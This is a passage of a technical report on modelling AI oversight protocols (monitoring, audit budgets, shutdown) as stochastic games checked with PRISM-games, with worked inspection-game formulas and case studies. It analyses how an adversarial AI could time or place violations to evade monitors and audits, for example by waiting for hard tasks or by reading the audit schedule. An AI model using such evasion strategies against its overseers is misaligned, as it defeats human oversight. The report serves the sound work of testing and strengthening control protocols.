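# Model checking games of AI oversight: monitoring, audit budgets and shutdown

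## How an oversight protocol is written as a game and searched

An oversight protocol is a fixed set of rules by which one party monitors, audits, corrects or stops a system it does not fully trust. Examples include a bank's rules for auditing its traders and a software company's rules for having a second program check the code an AI agent writes. Such rules usually come with a safety claim, for instance that at most one harmful change in a hundred will get through. Model checking can test such claims. Computer scientists developed it in the 1980s and have applied it most often to hardware designs. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program called a model checker examines every state the system can reach to decide whether the claim holds.

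The system being overseen may take oversight into account when it chooses its moves, so the model needs two players. The overseer runs the protocol, and the adversary picks the moves that are worst for safety. The adversary represents the worst the system could do, so a claim that holds against it also holds for any milder behaviour the model allows. This does not require assuming that the real system is malicious.

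This report considers three kinds of protocol. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the overseer trusts (the trusted monitor) scores the outputs of a stronger model that the overseer does not trust, and a high score leads to a closer look or a block. An audit budget limits how many outputs can be examined closely, so the overseer has to choose which ones to examine. A shutdown protocol gives the overseer a way to stop the system, but the system may have some influence over whether the stop happens. Real deployments can combine these protocols. For example, a monitor's scores may determine which outputs are audited, and a failed audit may trigger a shutdown.

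### What the modeller has to write down

Writing a protocol as a game starts with defining its states. A state contains all the information that affects what happens next, such as how many tasks and audits remain and whether a violation has already gone undetected. The next step is to define the moves each player can make in each state. The adversary might submit honest work or plant a violation, while the overseer might audit the work, accept it without an audit, or shut the system down.

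The modeller must also specify what each player can observe. A strategy determines what a player does in every situation it can distinguish, so a player cannot act on anything hidden from it. The modeller represents chance with probabilities. If a monitor has a detection rate of 0.8, a planted violation leads to a "caught" state with probability 0.8 and to an "escaped" state with probability 0.2. The modeller includes the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags, in the same way.

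The last part is the safety property, a precise statement of what must not happen, or may happen only with probability below a bound. An example is "Whatever the adversary does, the probability that a violation escapes within 100 tasks is below 0.05." A statement like "The system is safe" is too vague to qualify.

Most errors come from these choices, and the checker cannot correct them. For example, if the modeller forgets that the adversary could split one violation across two tasks, an otherwise exhaustive search will leave out the strategies that do this.

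### From Markov chains to stochastic games

The simplest probabilistic model is a Markov chain, which contains no choices, only a set of states and a fixed probability for each step from one state to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 10% chance of planting a violation in each task, that the monitor catches 80% of violations, and that a catch ends the deployment. Each task attempted then has a 2% chance of a missed violation and an 8% chance of a caught one. Over ten tasks, the chance of at least one missed violation is about 13%.

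A Markov decision process adds one decision-maker, whose action in each state sets the probabilities of the next state. Suppose the adversary can now choose when to commit its violation, and the tasks differ. The monitor still catches 80% of violations on nine tasks in ten, but only half on the tenth, which might involve long, complicated code. The adversary can see which kind of task it has. If it must commit the violation on the first task, it escapes with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. It does better by waiting for a hard task and committing the violation on an easy one only if that is the last task. Over ten tasks, this strategy escapes with probability 0.395, which approaches 0.5 as the number of tasks grows. An evaluator who planted test violations at random would measure an escape rate of 23% and so underestimate the risk from an adversary that waits.

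A stochastic game is the same kind of model with two or more decision-makers. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in the 1950s. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, define them so that the simpler models are special cases. In every state, each player picks an action from its own list, or idles if its list is empty, and the combination of actions determines the probabilities of the next state. If exactly one player has a choice in each state, the game is turn-based. If that player is the same in every state, the game is a Markov decision process.

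Fixing the overseer's strategy reduces a two-player game to a Markov decision process for the adversary, and fixing the adversary's strategy too leaves a Markov chain. Because a protocol is a fixed set of rules, checking a single protocol often needs only the Markov decision process. The full game is most useful when the overseer's choices are still open and the goal is to find the best protocol or to show that no protocol within the model can meet the bound.

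### Value iteration

The standard way to compute the worst case is value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the game. Write x(s, k) for the highest probability with which the adversary can force harm from state s within k steps, given that the overseer plays as well as it can. For a turn-based game, the formulas in Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, come to this, with the adversary as the player who maximises:

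```
x(s, k) = 1    if s is a harm state
x(s, 0) = 0    if s is any other state

for k > 0, in a state that is not a harm state:

x(s, k) = max over actions a of  Σ P(s, a, s') · x(s', k-1)
          where the adversary moves
x(s, k) = min over actions a of  Σ P(s, a, s') · x(s', k-1)
          where the overseer moves
```

Here P(s, a, s') is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and the sum runs over all next states s'. For the patient adversary above, which faces no opposing player, the results are 0.23 with one task left, 0.257 with two, 0.281 with three and 0.395 with ten.

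Over ten tasks of two sorts, that adversary has twenty situations in which to strike or wait, which makes about a million different strategies. Value iteration makes one comparison per situation instead of listing every strategy, and its answer holds against all of them and against random mixtures of them. Turn-based games belong to a harder complexity class than Markov decision processes, but Parker describes value iteration as effective and scalable on them in practice.

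When both players move at once, neither can simply take the best action, because the best action depends on what the other is doing at that moment. The program therefore builds a small table for each state, with a row for each overseer action a and a column for each adversary action b, and solves that table as a game in its own right:

```
x(s, k) = val(Z),   where  Z(a, b) = Σ P(s, (a, b), s') · x(s', k-1)
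```

The value val(Z) comes from the minimax theorem, a result about zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. By this theorem, there is a single number v such that the overseer has a strategy, possibly random, that limits the adversary to at most v whatever the adversary does, and the adversary has a strategy that secures at least v whatever the overseer does. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds both v and the strategies.

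A check's horizon is the number of steps it covers. The calculation is exact for a finite horizon, but for an infinite one the program repeats the update until the numbers hardly change. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that this stopping rule does not guarantee that the final figure is within a stated error. Methods that compute converging upper and lower bounds on the answer exist for Markov decision processes and turn-based games, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues named such methods for simultaneous games as something to investigate. There is therefore some reason to doubt a result in which a protocol only narrowly meets a bound over an infinite horizon.

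### Two tasks and one audit

The smallest interesting oversight game has two tasks and one audit. The adversary must plant one violation, in either task 1 or task 2. The overseer can audit one task, and the audit always finds a violation if there is one. The table gives the probability that the violation goes undetected.

| | Violation in task 1 | Violation in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit task 1 | 0 | 1 |
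| Audit task 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose first that the adversary sees which task the overseer has picked to audit before it acts, so the game is turn-based and the overseer moves first. If the overseer audits task 1, a violation escapes with probability 0 in task 1 and probability 1 in task 2. The adversary maximizes this probability, so it plants the violation in task 2. If the overseer audits task 2, the adversary plants it in task 1. The overseer wants to minimize the probability, but it is 1 whichever task the overseer audits. Picking the task by coin toss does not help, because the adversary sees the result before it acts.

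Now suppose the overseer and the adversary choose at the same time, and the overseer audits task 1 with probability p. A violation in task 1 escapes with probability 1 − p and a violation in task 2 with probability p. The adversary can get the larger of these probabilities, which is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 1/2. By choosing each task with equal probability, the adversary can escape half the time whatever the overseer does, so the value of the game is 1/2. The game has the same structure as matching pennies, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) solve in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, with the same even odds for both players.

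The audit is perfect in both versions, and the difference between 1/2 and 1 comes entirely from what the adversary knows when it moves. An AI system that can read the audit schedule is playing the first version, whatever the protocol's designers intended.

An overseer commits when it fixes its strategy first and the adversary chooses a reply knowing that strategy in full. In the toy game, the overseer can announce that it will toss a fair coin without losing anything, but it loses everything if it reveals the result of the toss. By the minimax theorem, the overseer can likewise announce its best random strategy in any zero-sum game without doing worse. When the two sides' aims only partly conflict, commitment can change the outcome, and game theorists use a different solution, the Stackelberg equilibrium. In 2023, Parker listed the Stackelberg equilibrium among the ideas that model checking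 had yet to explore.

Hiding a choice helps a player only if the player gains by being unpredictable. Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled investors whose profits fall if they cash in during the same month, and a market that can bar them from investing. If its rival could see its choice, the first investor could guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 over three months by investing at once. If the investors chose simultaneously, it could guarantee about 4.33 by investing in the first month with probability 0.49 and randomising again later. But when a single investor and the market moved simultaneously, the investor gained nothing from the change, since the market could already work out when investing was best.

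### PRISM-games: what goes in and what comes out

PRISM-games extends the model checker PRISM to stochastic games. The user supplies a text file that describes the game and a query that states the property to check. PRISM's *Modelling Language* explains that the file opens with a keyword for the type of game (`smg` for turn-based, `csg` for simultaneous) and divides the system into modules. Each module contains variables with a finite range and a list of commands. Each command has a condition and an update, and the update can assign probabilities to different outcomes. For example, a monitor with a detection rate of 0.8 can be written as a command in which detection has probability 0.8 and a miss has probability 0.2.

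The two-task toy takes a few lines, on the pattern of the rock-paper-scissors model that PRISM offers as a worked example:

```
csg
player overseer  m1 endplayer
player adversary m2 endplayer

module m1
  [audit1] true -> true;
  [audit2] true -> true;
endmodule

module m2
  [bad1] true -> true;
  [bad2] true -> true;
endmodule

module recorder
  result : [0..2] init 0;   // 1 = caught, 2 = escaped
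  [audit1,bad1] true -> (result'=1);
  [audit2,bad2] true -> (result'=1);
  [audit1,bad2] true -> (result'=2);
  [audit2,bad1] true -> (result'=2);
endmodule
```

Queries use a formal language in which double angle brackets enclose the names of the players on one side, `P` stands for probability and `F` for "eventually". PRISM's *Property Specification* gives the example `<<1>> P>=0.84 [ F<=3 c=2 ]`. It is true if player 1 has a strategy that brings about c = 2 within three steps with probability at least 0.84, whatever the other players do. With `Pmax=?` or `Pmin=?` in place of the bound, the query returns a probability instead of true or false. For the toy example, `<<adversary>> Pmax=? [ F<=1 result=2 ]` returns 1/2.

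The answer depends on the horizon, set by `<=1` in that query, because the model lets the players go on to another round after a catch. With a horizon of two rounds the answer is 3/4, with three it is 7/8, and with no limit it is 1. If a catch ends the game instead, the answer is 1/2 at every horizon. This change affects only what happens after a catch, so a description of the audit alone would not reveal it.

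Besides the number, the program can return a strategy that achieves it. If that strategy belongs to the adversary and breaks the safety property, it is a counterexample. In ordinary software checking, a counterexample is a single run that ends badly. One bad run can't refute a claim about probabilities, since a 5% bound allows some escapes, so the counterexample has to be a whole strategy. For example, if the protocol is "always audit task 1" and the claim is that violations escape at most half the time, the counterexample is "plant the violation in task 2", which escapes with probability 1. For the patient adversary, the counterexample is "wait for a hard task".

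According to PRISM's *Instructions*, the simulator shows the strategy's choice at each step of a run, and the program can also build the strategy into the game and check other properties against it. A user could check, for instance, how many false alarms the overseer faces during this particular attack. For Markov decision processes, PRISM's *Strategies* describes an export that lists the action for each state. These lists can be hard to understand, so a designer may learn that a protocol fails well before learning why. Parker remarks that models written by people have a visible structure which computed strategies typically lack, and that randomisation and memory make the strategies even harder to understand.

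### Exhaustive search, simulation and trained attackers

A designer can also test a protocol by simulation, which means fixing a strategy for each player, playing the game many times and counting how often harm occurs. Simulation works on models far too large to search, but it tests only the strategies that someone thought to include, and it often misses rare events. If harm occurs in one run in a million, a simulation of 10,000 runs has about a 99% chance of missing it.

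Another method is to train an adversary, for example by reinforcement learning, to beat the protocol. This improves on a fixed script because the attacker searches for its own strategy. If a trained attacker gets 30% of its violations through, the worst case is at least 30%. But if it gets nothing through, the protocol may be sound or training may have stopped too early.

Exhaustive search finds the worst case, or a close approximation to it. It can therefore establish that an attack does not exist, which neither of the other methods can do. Parker counts this as a traditional strength of model checking, in particular where chance and choice interact in ways that are hard to reason about unaided, and argues that adding more players strengthens the case for it. However, the guarantee applies only to the model. A trained attacker can be tested against the real monitor and may succeed through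 a flaw that nobody has written down. The two methods therefore provide different evidence, and a designer with the means should probably use both. The methods can also be combined. Parker proposes running verification on strategies produced by reinforcement learning, and names continuous state spaces as one of the obstacles.

### Limits of the tools

The first limit is size, because the number of states tends to multiply with every detail the modeller adds. In one model by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, three users share a radio channel and wait longer after each failed transmission, up to a cap. With the cap at 2 the game has 5,111 states, and with the cap at 6 it has 3,334,681. The program solved the largest version in a little over an hour, but only because the players had a real choice in very few of the states. When players had a choice in almost every state, the program could solve games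 of only some hundreds of thousands of states within two hours. These figures are from 2020, on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory for the job. Faster hardware will have raised them, but added detail still tends to multiply the number of states. Compact encodings that represent many states at once have helped with turn-based games, but Parker considers it unclear how to adapt them to simultaneous ones.

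For oversight, this is a reason to count tasks rather than track each one. A model that records whether each task is pending, clean or tainted has 3^n states for n tasks, which is more than a million for 13 tasks. A model that records only how many tasks and audits remain needs about 4,200 states for 200 tasks and 20 audits. The smaller model is fine as long as the tasks are interchangeable.

A second limit is that the methods so far require exact probabilities. They treat a detection rate of 0.8 as exactly 0.8, when in practice it is an estimate from a test set. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, call this requirement unrealistic in many real settings. Their extension of PRISM-games accepts intervals and computes the result under the worst probabilities the intervals allow. This handles uncertainty about a probability as long as the true value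 lies inside the interval.

Partial observability, where a player sees only part of the state, is the limitation that matters most for oversight. Overseers nearly always face it, since an overseer who could see every violation would not need to audit. PRISM lists three kinds of game that PRISM-games supports (turn-based, simultaneous and a turn-based kind with clocks), and none is partially observed. Simultaneous moves hide a choice only while the players are making it, and afterwards both sides see the full state. With a single decision-maker, the tools can handle partial observability, but the analysis is harder. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, explains that the program then has to reason about beliefs, meaning probabilities over the states the player might be in. In the tutorial's example this takes significantly longer than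 the fully observed version, and no algorithm can solve every such problem. Parker reported that much less work had been done on partially observed games with several players.

Modellers can sometimes get round this, depending on which player the model gives too much information. Suppose the overseer's rules are fixed and depend only on what the overseer really sees. Letting the adversary see the whole state then gives it extra strategies and takes none away, so a safety bound that holds in the model also holds against a less informed adversary. The bound may be too pessimistic. If the model stores the overseer's coin toss before the adversary moves, the escape probability in the two-task toy example is 1 instead of the true 1/2. Giving the overseer too much information is a worse mistake because it can make a protocol look safer than it is. If the adversary moves first in a turn-based version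 of the example and the overseer can respond to the full state, the overseer audits the tainted task every time. The escape probability is then 0, but only because the overseer can already see what the audit is supposed to find out.

AI control is the field of designing protocols for deploying untrusted AI models. *Games for AI Control* (Griffin, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) models the field's safety evaluations as a partially observable stochastic game. Games of this kind are documented more fully in other fields, so the worked cases that follow come from inspection, computer security, shutdown theory, aviation, language-model agents and verified software.

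## Energy sharing and message receipts: protocols checked against selfish players

In two case studies, the search found flaws in protocols that work well as long as everyone follows them. In one, neighbours share an electricity supply, and in the other, a sender wants proof that a message arrived.

### A protocol for sharing electricity

A microgrid is a neighbourhood that meets its own demand for electricity from local sources such as wind and solar power. Problems arise when every household draws power at once, so in 2011 Hildmann and Saffre proposed a protocol for spreading out demand. In each time step, a distribution manager contacts one household at random. If the household has a job to run, such as charging a car, it starts the job when the current price is below an agreed limit. If the price is above the limit, it starts the job with an agreed probability, P_start, and otherwise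 waits.

The price of running a job for one step equals the number of jobs running, so the total cost grows with the square of that number. One job costs 1 per step, and three jobs together cost 9 per step. Hildmann and Saffre simulated the protocol and found that it reduced peak demand and total cost while giving each household good value, provided every household followed it.

Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, modelled the protocol as a turn-based stochastic game with one player per household and checked it with PRISM-games. They covered three days of 16 steps each, let jobs last from one to four steps, and set the price limit at 1.5. At that limit, a household may start a job freely only when nothing else is running. The model has 5,302 states for two households and 6,241,312 for seven, the most they could analyse. Building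 and checking the largest version took about 21 minutes. Šimaitis, one of the team, reports in a doctoral thesis with the same title (2013) that the largest version needed about 20 gigabytes of memory.

### What a selfish household gains

Chen and colleagues first assumed that every household follows the protocol, and used the resulting Markov chain to find the best value of P_start. According to Šimaitis, this was 0.8 for three households and 0.6 for seven. For two households it was 1, so holding back brought no benefit.

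They then let some households ignore the price limit. PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* gives the query for a single household:

```
<<p1>> R{"value1"}max=? [ F time=max_time ]
```

`R` stands for reward, an amount that builds up during a run. The query returns the highest expected total that household 1 can guarantee itself by the end of the third day, whatever the other players do. The household earns 1/n for each step in which its job is one of n running. Chen and colleagues ran similar queries for groups of every size up to the whole neighbourhood and divided each result by the group's size.

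Single households and small groups could guarantee themselves more value per household than any larger group could. Chen and colleagues published the gains as a graph, without numerical values. Parker (2012) labelled the result a "strong incentive to deviate" in the slides for a talk, *Automated Game-theoretic Verification for Probabilistic Systems*.

The rules give households an incentive to ignore the limit. When one job is running and a second household starts its own, the second household earns 1/2 per step, its neighbour's earnings fall from 1 to 1/2, and the total cost rises from 1 to 4. If the second household backs off, it earns nothing, because the published code drops the job instead of postponing it. In a neighbourhood of seven, a household that follows the protocol starts 60% of the jobs that arrive when the price is high, while one that ignores the limit can start all of them.

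The size of the gap between small and large groups is less certain, because the scoring favours small groups. In PRISM's code, a group scores 1/n in each step when at least one of its jobs is running, where n is the total number of jobs running. It scores no more for running several jobs at once. If two households each run a job and no one else does, each scores 1/2 when counted alone but only 1/4 when counted as half of a pair. Some of the difference in the graph therefore comes from how the modellers defined value. The temptation to deviate doesn't depend on this, since a household that backs off still loses the job.

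### The penalty and the second check

Chen and colleagues then changed one rule to let the manager cancel one running job per step when the price is above the limit. When they ran the queries again on the new model, full cooperation gave the best value, and small groups could no longer guarantee themselves more by deviating. According to PRISM, a household deviating alone also risks a considerably lower payoff. This second result is more convincing because small groups came out behind even though the scoring favours them.

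However, the result depends on a very capable manager. In the repaired model, the manager is a player who sees every running job and chooses which one to cancel. It is outside the deviating group, so the query is evaluated as if it makes whichever choice hurts that group most. The check therefore shows that a manager can remove the incentive to deviate by cancelling the right jobs, but other ways of cancelling might fail. For example, if the manager always cancelled the oldest job, a selfish household could start a job at a high price, have its neighbour's job cancelled, and run alone. To test such a rule, the modeller would have to replace the manager's free choice with it and run the check again.

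The two checks also treat the households outside the deviating group differently. PRISM's notes on the model files show that in the first check every household was free to deviate, so the group's gain held even if the others worked against it. In the second check, as Šimaitis explains, the households outside the group followed the original protocol, so the check does not cover a neighbourhood in which several households deviate separately, each for its own benefit.

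A different repair would limit what a household can do. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) describes a method for computing restrictions on a potentially selfish user that keep the probability of deviating below 0.1 or 0.01. The method adds restrictions only where they are needed to meet the bound, and the designer can steer them towards particular times of day. A real system would need a way to enforce them, for instance through the household's meter.

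These studies offer no evidence from real homes for either repair. The model contains at most seven households with the same pattern of demand, each running one job at a time. A cancelled job loses only the value of its remaining steps, whereas a real wash that stops halfway may be worth nothing. The households also take turns, although real neighbours can switch on appliances at the same moment. Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider simultaneous moves more realistic for players who act without knowing each other's choices.

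### Exchanging a message for a receipt

In the second study, a seller sends a customer some information and wants a receipt, so that the customer cannot later deny having received it and refuse to pay. If either party sends everything first, the other can keep it and send nothing back. Markowitch and Roggeman designed a protocol that deals with this problem without a trusted third party.

In the protocol described by PRISM's *Non-Repudiation Protocol (Markowitch & Roggeman)*, the sender picks a secret number n and breaks the exchange into n messages. The recipient must acknowledge each message before the sender sends the next, and can decode the content only after receiving the last one. To find out whether a message is the last, the recipient has to try decoding, which takes longer than the deadline for acknowledging. If the deadline passes without an acknowledgement, the sender stops and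 accuses the recipient of cheating. The acknowledgement of the last message completes the receipt.

In the model, every message has the same probability p of being the last, so an exchange takes 1/p messages on average, or 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. An acknowledgement takes at least 1 time unit, the deadline is 5 units and decoding takes 8. PRISM computed a probability of 1 that an exchange with an honest recipient finishes successfully.

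The first malicious recipient can withhold an acknowledgement and try to decode. Because decoding takes it past the deadline, it gets only one guess at which message is the last. Its best chance of getting the information without completing the receipt is p, and waiting for a later message doesn't improve it. This agrees with the designers' fairness claim that a cheat succeeds with at most a small probability. The sender can make that probability as small as it likes by sending more messages.

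The second malicious recipient also has a faster decoding method, which takes 4 units of time and works a quarter of the time. Four is less than the deadline of five, so the recipient can try it on a message, acknowledge if it gets nothing, and carry on as if nothing had happened. PRISM shows the resulting probabilities in graphs, but the published code is simple enough to solve by hand. Let v be the recipient's chance of eventually succeeding, counted from the arrival of a message. It succeeds on that message with probability p/4. Otherwise it acknowledges, and the exchange continues with probability 1 − p:

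```
v = p/4 + (1 - p/4)(1 - p) · v,   so   v = 1/(5 - p)
```

| Recipient | Chance of cheating successfully, p = 0.01 | Chance of cheating successfully, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious, slow decoding only | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Malicious, with fast decoding | 0.200 | 0.204 |

Sending more messages protects the sender against the first cheat but hardly at all against the second. When a failed attempt carries no penalty, the recipient can try on every message, so a longer exchange only gives it more attempts. The attack does take time, and with p = 0.01, using the fast method on the first ten messages has only about a 2.4% chance of success. A check that covers only ten messages could therefore find that the protocol meets a 5% bound, even though the full exchange exceeds it.

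### How the model hides the number of messages

The recipient must not know n, but the tools let players see the whole state. According to a comment in PRISM's code, if the model fixed n at the start, the recipient could read it and win with probability 1. The modellers therefore never store n. Instead, whenever it matters whether a message is the last, the model makes it the last with probability p.

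This solves the problem for the first malicious recipient but introduces a small error for the second. If the fast method works and reveals that a message is not the last, the real exchange would have to continue. In the model, the acknowledgement triggers a new draw, which can still end the exchange. The recipient's correct probability of success is 0.25, because every exchange has a last message, the recipient tries its fast method on it, and the method works a quarter of the time. The model gives about 0.20, which makes the protocol look somewhat safer than it is. The model checker solves the model correctly, so a user would have to compare the code with the protocol to notice the error.

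Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2019), in *Verification and Control of Turn-Based Probabilistic Real-Time Games*, also made the sender a player, who chooses how long to wait before each message. Time in this game is continuous, which would give infinitely many states, so they replaced the clocks with whole-number counters. They proved that, under certain conditions on the model, this does not change the best probability a player can achieve. They found that the sender can delay a cheating recipient's success to some extent by waiting, but cannot make it less likely.

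PRISM does not propose a repair. One option is to cut the deadline from 5 units to 3, below the 4 that the fast method needs. Any attempt to decode would then end the exchange, and the recipient's best chance would fall back to p. But honest recipients in the model may take up to 5 units to reply, so the sender would accuse some of them of cheating. A recipient with an even faster method could also still cheat within the new deadline.

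How fast a real recipient could decode depends on the cryptography and hardware. The times and the 25% success rate in PRISM's model are illustrative and were not measured on an actual system. The deadline also has to allow for network delay, and the comments in PRISM's code for the malicious recipient list a delay on the sender's messages as a possible extension.

### From counterexample to repair

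A model in which everyone follows the protocol cannot show either flaw. In the honest electricity model, a household facing a high price starts its job with probability P_start, and no household can choose to ignore the limit. In the honest receipt model, the recipient has no action for decoding early. Running more simulations would not reveal a move that the model leaves out, so Hildmann and Saffre's results can be correct and still not show what selfish households would do. Parker uses the energy study as an example when arguing for exhaustive analysis.

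A modeller can find such flaws by starting from the honest version, replacing a fixed rule with a choice and searching for a counterexample. In the energy study, the counterexample is a strategy of starting jobs whatever the price. In the receipt study, it is a strategy of trying the fast method on every message. The designer then changes the rules to block that strategy, updates the model and runs the search again.

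The second search has to cover every strategy, because an adversary will adapt to the repair. With the deadline cut to 3, the old attack on the receipt protocol would succeed with probability p/4, since the recipient would get a single try with a method that works a quarter of the time. A full search would show that the recipient now does better with the slow method, which succeeds with probability p. At p = 0.1, a designer who only replayed the old attack would estimate the remaining risk at 2.5%, when it is 10%.

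## Inspections on a fixed budget

An overseer with a fixed audit budget must decide when to audit, and an adversary that can count past audits will plan accordingly. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies this problem for treaties that let inspectors check only some suspicious events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves a more general version with an explicit formula. Because the formula doesn't depend on a search program, modellers can also use it to test whether their search program gives correct results.

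### The game at each stage

The game lasts n periods. The overseer has m inspections and can use at most one per period. The adversary intends up to k violations, also at most one per period. The adversary sees every inspection, so it always knows how many remain. The overseer learns of a violation only by inspecting in the same period. In von Stengel's version, an inspection always finds a violation if there is one, and catching one ends the game.

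The adversary earns a reward for each successful violation and keeps it even if the overseer catches a later one. The rewards can differ between violations. In von Stengel's example, a state diverts nuclear material in several steps, and the step that gives it enough for a bomb is worth the most. When k violations remain, r_k is the reward for the next one. If the overseer catches that violation, the adversary loses b · r_k, where b is the penalty factor. We first assume that the game is zero-sum.

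Let v(n, m, k) be the overseer's expected payoff when both sides play as well as they can. In each period the two sides choose at the same time, and the overseer's payoffs are:

| | Adversary acts legally | Adversary commits a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects | v(n−1, m−1, k) | b · r_k, and the game ends |
| Overseer does not inspect | v(n−1, m, k) | v(n−1, m, k−1) − r_k |

The recursion ends in two cases. If at least as many inspections as periods remain, the overseer can inspect in every period, so the adversary acts legally and the value is 0. If no inspections remain, the adversary commits a violation in every period until it runs out of periods or violations.

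In between, both sides have to randomise. If the overseer were sure to inspect, the adversary would act legally and the inspection would be wasted. If the overseer were sure not to inspect, the adversary would commit a violation. Solving the table for every stage gives:

```
s(n, m)    = Σ C(n, i) · b^(m-i)             for i = 0 to m
t(n, m, k) = Σ r_(k+1-i) · C(n-i, m)         for i = 1 to k

v(n, m, k) = - t(n, m, k) / s(n, m)
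p(n, m)    = s(n-1, m-1) / s(n, m)
```

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, and p(n, m) is the probability that the overseer inspects in the current period. The recursion has about n · m · k stages. A full game tree would be exponentially larger, because every past pattern of inspections would count as a separate situation.

### Three periods and one inspection

In a game with three periods, one inspection and one intended violation, setting both the reward and b to 1 means that the adversary loses as much when caught as it gains when it escapes. When only the last period remains, the value is 0 if the inspection is still available and −1 if it has been used.

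When two periods remain and the inspection is unused, inspecting gives the overseer +1 if the adversary commits its violation now and −1 if it acts legally, because the adversary can then commit the violation freely in the last period. Not inspecting gives the overseer −1 if the adversary commits the violation now and 0 if it acts legally. If the overseer inspects with probability 1/3, its expected payoff is −1/3 whatever the adversary does, so that is the value of this stage.

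In the first period, inspecting gives −1 if the adversary waits and +1 if it acts, as before. Not inspecting gives −1/3 if the adversary waits and −1 if it acts. The overseer inspects with probability 1/4, which gives it an expected payoff of −1/2 whether or not the adversary waits. The formula gives the same value, with s(3, 1) = 4 and t(3, 1, 1) = 2.

Over the whole game, the single inspection falls in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2. The last period is the most likely to be inspected because the penalty deters the adversary only if an inspection is still available. The value of −1/2 is a payoff, not an escape probability. An adversary that strikes in the first period escapes with probability 3/4, and the overseer's gain when it catches the adversary reduces its average loss to 1/2.

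Von Stengel assumes that inspections always detect violations, but a detection rate d is easy to add when there is only a single violation. An inspected violation then gives the overseer b with probability d and −1 with probability 1 − d, so d·b − (1 − d) replaces b in the formula. With b = 1 and d = 0.8, this is 0.6, and the value falls from −1/2 to −2/3.6 = −5/9. The probability that the overseer inspects in the first period rises from 0.25 to 0.28.

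### Violations the overseer never sees

The recursion gives the overseer information it would not have in practice. After an uninspected period, the next stage depends on whether a violation took place, as if the overseer knew. Giving the overseer extra information is usually a serious modelling mistake, but von Stengel proves that it makes no difference in this game.

If the adversary intends only one violation and has already succeeded, it will act legally from then on, and the overseer's choices no longer matter. The overseer can therefore act as if the violation were still to come.

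With several violations, the argument depends on the formula for p(n, m), which contains neither k nor the rewards. If the adversary in the example intends two violations instead of one, the value drops from −1/2 to −3/4, but the overseer still inspects with probability 1/4 and then 1/3. It would do the same whether or not it had missed a violation, so a modeller can solve the game with a tool that shows both players the full state, such as PRISM-games, and still get the right answer for an overseer that sees much less.

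Von Stengel also proves that this works only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. Suppose two periods and one inspection remain, and the penalty is always 1. If the next violation is worth 1, the overseer should inspect now with probability 1/3, but if it is worth 10, the probability should be 10/21, or about 0.48. An overseer that did not know how many violations had already succeeded would not know which probability to use. The condition could easily fail with AI systems. If the penalty is a shutdown, and the system loses the same amount from it whatever it did, the condition holds only when all violations are worth the same to the system or when it loses nothing from being shut down.

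### When a catch costs the adversary nothing

Suppose a catch ends the game but carries no further penalty, so b = 0. With one intended violation and a detection rate of d, the violation escapes with probability

```
1 - d · m/n
```

Two arguments prove this without the general formula. First, the overseer can choose its m inspection periods at random, with every set of m periods equally likely. If m' inspections and n' periods remain, the chance of an inspection in the next period is m'/n'. This chance rises after a period without an inspection and falls after a period with one. The two effects cancel on average, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing when to violate. An inspection coincides with the violation with probability m/n and detects it with probability d·m/n.

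Second, the adversary can commit its violation in one of the n periods, chosen at random. The overseer has no information about which period that is, so m inspections include it with probability at most m/n. The overseer can therefore keep the escape probability from exceeding 1 − d·m/n, and the adversary can keep it from falling below that, so 1 − d·m/n is the value of the game. The two-task game with one audit is the case n = 2, m = 1, d = 1.

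For ten periods, two inspections and a detection rate of 0.9, the escape probability is 0.82. Good detection does little when the overseer can inspect only a fifth of the periods. Even if it inspected every period, it would still miss 10% of violations. To keep the escape probability to 5% or less, an overseer needs a detection rate of at least 0.95, however many periods it inspects.

The game ends when the adversary is caught, which limits an adversary that intends many violations. Suppose that b = 0, each successful violation earns a reward of 1, and an inspection always detects a violation in the same period. By von Stengel's formula, an adversary that tries as often as is useful to it then succeeds (n − m)/(m + 1) times on average over n periods with m inspections. With ten periods and two inspections, the average is 8/3.

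The single-violation result makes a good test for a model checker. The game has fewer than a hundred states if the model records only the periods left, the inspections left and the outcome. The right query asks for the highest probability of an escape. It scores a catch and a game without violations equally, as zero, which matches b = 0. A correct model should return 0.82, and common modelling mistakes give other answers:

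| Model with n = 10, m = 2, d = 0.9 | Escape probability |
|---|---|
| Correct model | 0.82 |
| Adversary sees whether the current period is inspected before it acts | 1 |
| Overseer sees whether there is a violation before it decides to inspect | 0.1 |
| Adversary can try again after a catch | 1 |
| Adversary gives up once every remaining period will be inspected | 0.818 |

The last mistake, and the easiest to miss, is putting b = −0.1 into von Stengel's formula without changing the rule that the adversary acts legally when it faces certain inspection. That rule makes sense when inspections catch every violation, but here an inspected violation escapes one time in ten, and an adversary with nothing to lose will take the chance. Over a fixed number of periods, the program's answer should be exact apart from rounding, so a difference of 0.002 indicates an error.

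The strategies provide a second test. At every stage, the overseer should inspect with probability m'/n', which starts at 0.2, and the adversary should strike with probability 1/n', which starts at 0.1.

### Announcing the schedule

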